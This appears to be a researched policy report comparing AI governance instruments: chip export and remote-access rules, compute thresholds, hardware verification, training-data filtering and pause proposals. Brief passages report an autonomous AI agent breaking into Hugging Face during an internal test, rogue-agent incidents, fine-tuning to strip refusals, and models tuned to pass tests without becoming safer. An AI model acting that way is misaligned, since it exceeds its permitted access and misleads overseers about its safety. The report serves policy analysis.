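# Which AI governance instruments work when compute, data and deployment interact across many actors

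## Which instruments are proposed, and whom does each one bind?

AI governance is the laws, standards, contracts and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer adjusts these weights by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. A typical chatbot depends on a chip designer, a cloud company, several data suppliers and a developer, and other firms and people decide what happens to the model after training. It matters whom a proposed rule binds, because a law that binds only one of these actors doesn't constrain the others.

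US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Congress had still passed no comprehensive statute as of December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and several of the instruments described here exist only as federal bills. Curl and Rozenshtein sort interventions by which of seven kinds of actor they target. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells applications built on them.

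### From chip to user

A company that wants to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, first needs chips. Nvidia holds 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that leading factories use. These firms control who gets hardware. They know what they sold and to whom, but chips are general-purpose, and the seller does not ordinarily learn what the buyer computes on them.

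Most developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, usually Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Because the provider bills by use, it already measures operations, chip-hours and energy, and it can cut a customer off at once. It knows less about what the computation is for. Closer monitoring would reveal more but could expose the customer's trade secrets.

Data comes from web scrapes, crowd-work platforms and specialist labelling companies. These suppliers control what goes into a dataset and on what terms, and they are well placed to know where the data came from. Their control weakens once they hand the data over because data, unlike chips, is easy to copy.

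The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, chooses the training method, runs the training and tests the result. For a time it may be the only party that can observe what the model does. It also decides how to release the model. If it offers the model as a hosted service, it keeps the weights and can log requests, refuse some of them or close an account. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify them. The seven-stage map has no separate place for the hosts of those files, such as Hugging Face. This omission matters for the study of open weights because a host can remove a file and count its downloads, though it cannot track the copies people have downloaded.

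A deployer then builds a product on the model, such as a hiring tool or a companion chatbot. It controls the instructions, the filters and the sign-up rules, and its product's use is specific enough for a regulator to set concrete standards, such as a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool. Curl and Rozenshtein place "complementary and enabling platforms" next. These are the marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks that turn an AI output into a purchase, an errand or a broadcast. They keep detailed records of transactions but often cannot tell whether an AI system is behind one. The user comes last, chooses the purpose, and may be anonymous or in another country.

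### Fine-tuning, distillation and internal deployment

The path from chip to user suggests that each actor finishes its work and passes the result on. Three common practices break that order.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better discharge letters, while someone else might do it to remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model with open weights, but customers can fine-tune a hosted model only if the developer offers this as a service, and the developer can watch how they use it. In both cases, a downstream party takes over part of the developer's role.

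In distillation, someone sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities without repeating the computation that produced them. Ordinary customer access can be enough, without access to the weights. The first model's developer in effect becomes a data supplier, possibly against its will.

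Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. For example, the company's engineers might have it write code or run experiments. This use involves no outside deployer or customer, and a duty that begins at release does not apply to it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately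 trying to make a system misbehave). Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. On this description, the bill would probably not cover a repeat of that breach, both because it began in a test and because an unreleased model would not meet the revenue threshold. A newly launched model would also fall outside the bill, since it would have no revenue from the previous year.

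### The main instruments

The table shows which actors each instrument binds. An instrument binds an actor if it gives that actor a legal duty or exposes it to a legal penalty. It may also affect many actors it does not bind.

| Instrument | What it does | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts training or deployment above a stated level for a time | Developers; cloud providers, if they must refuse the work | Before or during training, or before deployment |
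| Licensing | Forbids an activity without prior permission | Developers; in some designs cloud providers or auditors | Before training or release |
| Open-weight restriction | Forbids publication of weights or sets conditions on it | Developers; hosts of weights, if the rule names them | At release |
| Export control | Requires government permission to supply chips, or access to them, to certain foreign buyers | Chip makers and sellers; cloud providers, if the rule covers rental | At sale or rental |
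| Data control | Limits what firms may collect, sell or train on | Data suppliers and developers | Mostly before training |
| Audit | Has an outside body examine a model or a company's safety practices | Developers | Before release or at intervals |
| Incident reporting | Requires notice of serious failures by a deadline | Developers and deployers | After a failure |
| Liability | Makes a party pay for harm it caused | Developers, deployers and users | After harm |

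Actual bills combine these instruments. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most tasks or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department is staffed and has written safety rules. Licensing would then replace the pause, with companies needing a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release each advanced model.

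A domestic pause does not bind foreign developers. To address this, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

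Licensing can also bind organisations other than the developer. Some researchers propose requiring cloud providers to get government approval before allowing a very large training run, an idea Curl and Rozenshtein class as speculative. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill of July 2026, would license auditors instead. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that advocates this model and so is not a neutral source, describes competing verification organisations whose licences the government could revoke if their work fails in practice.

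The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about frontier models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements. The bill sets a compute threshold and applies to developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the auditor would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

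The text is still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, was adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. These duties would cover at least one form of internal deployment.

Export control is the instrument the US government has used longest in its dealings with AI abroad, beginning with chip rules in late 2022. It binds sellers, so for some time a Chinese developer who could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in an overseas data centre. This is a simple case of leakage, because the same activity moved to a layer that the chip rules did not cover. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this loophole on 16 November 2026.

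Data control is mostly older privacy law applied to AI. Illinois requires companies to get opt-in consent before collecting biometric data, which affects the training of facial recognition. In cases of serious misuse, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete the models they trained on the data, so a developer can lose a model because of how it collected the data.

Incident reporting has precedents in aviation, medical devices and self-driving cars, but a general-purpose AI system has no obvious equivalent of a crash. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a policy dialogue whose participants asked for shared terms to separate near misses from failures. How those terms are defined determines how much a regulator learns before anyone gets hurt.

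Liability is spread across more actors than any of the other seven instruments. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained more caution into the model, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the content and the user could have checked it. Tort law usually holds liable the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but people will disagree about who that is in this example. Under California's AB 316, a defendant cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously.

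### Why the layers interact

A model's capabilities depend jointly on compute, data and algorithms. More chips add little if the data is poor, and a better training method can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations. If a new method halves the operations needed, a run that took 2 × 10^26 operations takes 10^26 and no longer exceeds the FRONTIER Act's threshold, though the model is just as capable. Restricting one input can also speed up progress in another. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be an unintended result of limits on its access to chips. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how efficient DeepSeek would have become without those limits.

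Harm depends on still more. The ability that produces a phishing email also produces ordinary marketing copy, and detailed knowledge of virology serves vaccine research as well as weapons. Whoever deploys the model, for whom and with what safeguards makes much of the difference. Rules on chips or training therefore hit good and bad uses alike, while rules on deployment can be more exact but require someone to watch particular uses. (This is one of seven design factors that Curl and Rozenshtein propose for choosing among interventions.)

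Effects also run back up the chain. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) uses a coarser map with an infrastructure layer, a "logical" layer of models and software, and a social layer of applications and people. In its example, a rule about fair outcomes in, say, hiring may force a change in the data used to train the underlying model. The three-layer map is less useful for identifying who has a legal duty, but it makes effects between layers easier to notice. Data, for instance, originates in people's use of applications, is stored in data centres and returns to the models as training material.

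### Four meanings of "works"

People who say that an instrument works, or does not, may be making any of four claims:

- It covers the actors that matter.
- It changes what those actors do.
- It reduces harm.
- It does so at an acceptable cost.

Evidence that an instrument passes one of these tests is not evidence that it passes another. Even if every company covered by the AI Kill Switch Act complied fully, the Act could still miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face because its coverage was too narrow.

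An official can much more easily establish whether a developer submitted a model for review, or whether a chip crossed a border, than whether a company's internal practices match its public promises. Heavy penalties do not make up for difficulty in detecting violations, since research on deterrence finds that the certainty of getting caught matters far more than the severity of the punishment. The 20-year prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill would deter forbidden training runs to the extent that somebody could detect them.

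A rule may change behaviour without reducing harm. Developers might tune their models to pass a required test without making them any safer, and a regulator who counted passes would record a success. To show that a rule reduced harm, one needs to estimate what would have happened without it. There may be enough cases of fraud or faulty hiring decisions to attempt this, but there are no cases of a catastrophe that has never occurred, so the argument has to rest on how the rule would prevent it.

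Export limits on advanced chips constrain medical research and climate modelling as well as weapons work, and extensive testing duties burden the largest firms least. Each side tends to cite its own cost figures. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if the figure is right, judging the override would also require knowing how much harm those state laws prevent.

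## How far do limits on chips and training data reach?

Compute, the processing power that trains or runs a model, can be detected, withheld and measured in ways that data and algorithms cannot. Outsiders can detect large-scale use because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, some of which satellites can photograph. A seller can refuse a buyer, and a chip that one company is using at full capacity is unavailable to others. Engineers can also count the floating-point operations (FLOP) that a run performs. The narrow supply chain makes these properties easier to exploit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below the 14-nanometre class in 2023.

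Governments have relied mostly on measuring the compute used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US reporting rule, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Both rules relied on the developer's own compute figure. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check it.

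### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP of training to produce today, and better algorithms make training g times more efficient each year. After t years, the same capability takes C/g^t FLOP. With C at 10^26, two years of progress reduce the compute required to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 3, or 2.8 × 10^24 if g is 6. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

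Nobody knows g precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. At 1.8, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 takes almost four years. The estimate comes from comparing models that also differ in size and training data, and the rate for general language ability may not hold for specific skills such as virology.

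Growing compute budgets have the opposite effect. Ansari cites a finding that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. A developer that followed this trend from 7 × 10^24 FLOP would cross 10^26 within two years, though its model might be unremarkable by then. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more developers but also misses more models with a given capability.

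Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to examine the newest and most capable systems closely, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If they want to catch every model that could help somebody make a pathogen, it should fall, and it would soon cover a lot of harmless academic and business work.

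### Distillation, inference and training over many sites

Efficiency gains happen whether or not anyone is trying to avoid a rule, but developers can also choose methods that keep their official compute count low. Ansari reports an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos in which a company trains a "teacher" model above the threshold, never deploys it, and distils it into a smaller model for sale. A law whose duties begin at release would not cover the teacher, nor would it cover the smaller model, whose training used too little compute. Developers can also enlarge a model after an initial run below the threshold, or improve one by fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute.

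Another method is to spend more compute on inference, when the finished model is run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it generates many candidate answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. None of the EU, US and UK threshold schemes the paper discusses attaches a duty to inference. However, a company that economises on training in this way spends more on every request and needs more chips to serve many users, so a limit on chip supply can still constrain it where a training threshold would not.

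Developers may also spread training over several sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the computers training one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent communication makes a run harder to recognise from outside. Someone could also split a run among cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. It remains unclear whether training over slow connections can keep up with the frontier, so for now it is a better way to hide a medium-sized run than a record-breaking one.

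### US chip controls, from sale to rental

Export controls act on the supply of chips, so they don't depend on a developer's account of its training. Their weak point has been chip rental. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but it didn't say whether this covered renting out time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of such chips as the controls tightened. By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their most advanced models in South-East Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by the Russian outlet ServerNews in *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались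 тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*.

During 2026 the US government loosened its rules on selling chips to China and tightened those on renting them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January rule under which BIS no longer presumes it will refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. BIS now judges each application separately, and the exporter must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply.

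The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is the one that addresses rental. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, although companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

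National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, converts this to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. That is very little for frontier work. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 760 of them running at 40 percent of that rate would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

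The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if, after the chips are sold, the centre starts to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold. Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent computing capacity in Virginia, though its analysts expect BIS to clarify this. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, so a firm might stay below it by dividing its work among unconnected operators. Training would then be slower.

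BIS may also lack the legal authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided as a service. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule barred such rentals all along. If a data centre operator challenges the rule in court, the agency's earlier advice will be evidence against it.

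The November rule also removes a Biden-era export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Chinese company may need a licensed supplier to train a model on American chips abroad, even though that export control no longer applies to the finished weights of an American model.

### What the controls have done to Chinese compute

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how much compute Chinese companies have, and the estimates are rough. Analysts usually convert different chips into "H100-equivalents". In April 2026 the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access. The author was confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and remote access are hard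 to observe.

A ChinaTalk article with the same title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached nearly the same number from the demand side. It estimated that China's AI workloads require about 558,000 chips and assumed that only 20 percent of the country's installed chips are running at a given moment. The article gives 10 to 30 percent as the plausible range, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two articles is weaker support for the number than it looks.

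The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, gives a higher estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips supplying about 65 percent of the capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports the institute's projection that remote access would make up a quarter of Chinese compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

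ChinaTalk estimated a fifth in November, down from more than a third in April, when it used an earlier model. Its analysts think rented chips matter more for frontier training, where they supply about a third of usable compute, because they sit in larger clusters than domestically made chips.

In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the new rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half of it, the delay would be five to six months. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute because Chinese developers can also learn from American models. The largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will stop once BIS has granted licences and some customers have found ways around it.

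There are some early signs of an effect. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns and before BIS issued the rule. One unnamed source cited by Lin thought the restrictions could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, which was already late, into 2027. Another expected the interval between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas compute.

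Chinese chips could eventually replace American ones, but they are slower and not yet available in quantity. The leading Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, has about a third of the processing speed of Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Low output is a bigger problem than speed. ServerNews relays an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Controls may well encourage Chinese investment in chips, and a game-theoretic study that Ansari cites found that very strict controls can backfire in this way.

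Smuggling is even harder to measure, because prosecuted cases cover only what investigators found. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, this is around 5,000 chips, or less than 0.2 percent of ChinaTalk's April total.

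A larger case may follow, as ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Nobody has established what share of those chips, if any, was diverted. Still, the investigation casts some doubt on the view, which Belfield attributed to most assessments in 2025, that diversion is small and insignificant.

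### The dispute over DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the company claimed could rival leading American systems. The widely cited training cost of about $6 million covered only the final run of the underlying model, V3, and left out earlier experiments. Gomes takes R1 as evidence that export controls and access restrictions cannot by themselves prevent the development of highly capable models. He adds that restrictions move activity to smugglers, offshore providers and private hardware, where nobody can audit it.

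Supporters of the controls see R1 differently, as evidence of what a talented team could do with chips bought before the bans took effect. Sources told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips before then. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) argues that scarce compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions.

Anthropic, which competes with these companies and so has an interest in the outcome, goes further, arguing that compute shortages hold Chinese developers back and that they have stayed close only by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April 2026 that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much.

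More recent evidence somewhat supports the second reading. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in an analysis on X that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. This is not an official finding. If he is right, these companies' recent progress depended on gaps in the controls.

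Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16-fold. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals two years of growth, but the average lag is less than a third of that. Distillation and efficient engineering probably account for some of the difference. Some of it may also be an artefact, since the 16-fold figure is a national total that several American developers divide among competing projects.

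Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. If they were meant to stop Chinese developers from building capable models, they failed, as R1 and its successors show. They have probably had some effect if the aim was to limit how many such models those developers can train and how widely they can run them, though nobody can say how much.

### Customer checks and chips that report on themselves

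Both compute thresholds and rental rules require someone to find out who is computing what, and cloud providers are the obvious candidates. Under know-your-customer rules, which lawmakers have borrowed from banking, a provider verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

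Under the November rule, BIS expects a chip exporter to obtain and keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or Macau owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter has to resolve the matter before it ships.

These checks are better at establishing who is using the chips than what they are used for. The rule exempts chips that run only "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose the next video for a viewer. DayOne operates the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, and ChinaTalk reports that 69 percent of DayOne's revenue comes from a single technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance runs recommender systems and also trains frontier models, so someone has to determine which of the two the chips are used for.

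Software can help somewhat. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power draw, network traffic and chip activity, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Recognising AI training is also easier than distinguishing a recommender from a chatbot.

A customer that one provider rejects can go to another or split its work among several. Preventing this requires providers to share customer information, which raises privacy and trade-secret problems. Cloud checks also don't cover companies that own their chips. Some researchers therefore want the chips themselves to produce the evidence. Ansari drew on published engineering and policy research to rate 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms by how close they are to use.

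| Readiness | Examples from Ansari's taxonomy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls | Cannot show precisely what a chip computed |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, software checks of a chip's location | Need cooperation between providers and countries |
| Requires research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of training, remote off-switches | No working version that could withstand a determined state |
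| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments approve it cryptographically | No prototype |

A location check is one of the simpler of these mechanisms. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimate that the system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The check could detect that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese customer was using a chip still in Malaysia.

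Counting operations on the chip would address thresholds more directly. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor all the data going in and out. Nobody has published how much this would slow computation. Some chips can also prove that they ran a particular program without revealing the data, but current versions do this for one chip at a time, while frontier training runs use thousands.

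Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 400 in five and a half years. By the time metering was in place, much smaller training runs on chips without meters could produce the capabilities that worried its designers.

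Ansari also warns that advanced chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime, so that governments could no longer require a small group of manufacturers to install the meters. This long lead time matters for international agreements and for any attempt to enforce a halt through compute controls, because most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty don't exist yet.

According to Ansari, the chips don't need perfect security. A state with a specialised laboratory can break into a single chip, but doing so for thousands would be far too expensive. Tampering would only need to leave marks that an inspector could find later, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. The political objection is harder to meet. A country that buys chips a foreign government can switch off depends on that government's goodwill, and sharing control of the switch among several governments is so far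 only an idea.

Controls at inference are more readily available. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates another 20 mechanisms that monitor or restrict a model while it runs, and finds that 15 have a technical basis in commercial use. This rating assumes that the model's host cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that hosts the model, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. The ratings also leave out models that people run on their own computers. Inference monitoring intrudes more on privacy than training checks because the provider must examine individual requests from a very large number of users.

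### Data as a separate lever

Data is harder to control than chips because copies spread easily, often without the first owner's knowledge. Privacy law can punish unauthorised copying afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein describe how Clearview AI scraped billions of images from platforms such as Facebook for its facial recognition system. A lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and other states' laws ended in a $50 million settlement, but by 2023 American police had already run nearly a million searches with the system.

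Companies also create new data by using AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese manufacturers collect proprietary industrial data as they deploy AI in their factories. Open models reduce the compute these manufacturers need, so limits on training chips do little to slow the data collection. A foreign government has no obvious way to restrict data that a Chinese factory collects about its own machines.

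However, a developer can choose what to leave out of its own training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of the models, they used a multi-stage filter to remove text about biological threats from the training data. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

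This is among the more promising results for anyone who wants to release a model's weights, because the usual safeguards are so easy to remove. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were also small compared with frontier systems, which might be better at inferring the missing information from related science left in the training data. Finally, the tests measured knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability, since nobody can responsibly test the ability itself.

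Filtering training data suits subjects where the hazardous material is rare and easy to recognise. It would work less well for hacking, where much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming. It also depends on each developer's willingness to filter, because any developer with enough chips can train on the unfiltered text.

Genetic sequences and laboratory measurements are a second kind of training data in biology. The training data for Evo 2, an open genome model released in 2025, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. But many of those genomes are in public databases, so a user can fine-tune the model on them.

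Restricting access would be more effective for data that isn't public yet, such as new measurements of which mutations make a virus spread more easily. These measurements are expensive, and only a few laboratories can make them, so they are scarce in some of the ways that make chips governable. Under a tiered system, most biological data would stay open. Researchers would need to prove their identity and purpose to get more sensitive datasets, and could analyse the most dangerous ones only on a secure computer that doesn't allow downloads. Such a system would slow legitimate vaccine research somewhat, and it would have to be in place before the data is published because it would have little effect afterwards.

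Disclosure is less demanding for developers. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This may help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles, but a summary of trillions of words can't show that a particular hazardous document was absent. Cryptographic records made during training could in principle prove its absence without revealing the rest of the dataset. Ansari lists this technique, along with the on-chip meters, among those that still need research and development.

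## What would a pause need in order to hold?

Chip controls limit what a developer can buy, whereas a pause means it stops using hardware it already has, often while competitors carry on. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work for weeks at a time, so there is now some evidence about voluntary pauses, but none yet about a compulsory halt to frontier development.

### Four proposals that share a name

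One company can pause by itself, or the leading companies can pause together. A conditional pause begins only when a model reaches a dangerous capability or its developer lacks a required safeguard. An international halt would bind developers in every country able to build such models, and some of its supporters want it to be permanent.

The best-known call for an industry pause was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Later that year, a group of people worried about AI debated pausing, and Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviewed the debate. Many of them had signed the letter, but none would defend a simple six-month pause. The review explains that most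 people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next large training run anyway.

The debaters preferred other designs. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers wait until just before models become dangerous and then stop for as long as their lead allows. A "regulatory" pause lasts until a government has built an agency to examine new models. Debaters who expected advanced models to deceive any regulator favored a total stop.

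After a series of incidents with rogue AI agents in 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The letter's request is weaker than the one in 2023 because it would leave the decision to slow down for later.

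The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now favour something close to a conditional pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a rule would still require a developer that failed the test to stop.

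The Sanders–Casar bill combines a regulatory pause with a permanent ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, a ban on systems able to deceive humans could cover chatbots already on sale, so the bill's scope depends heavily on its definitions.

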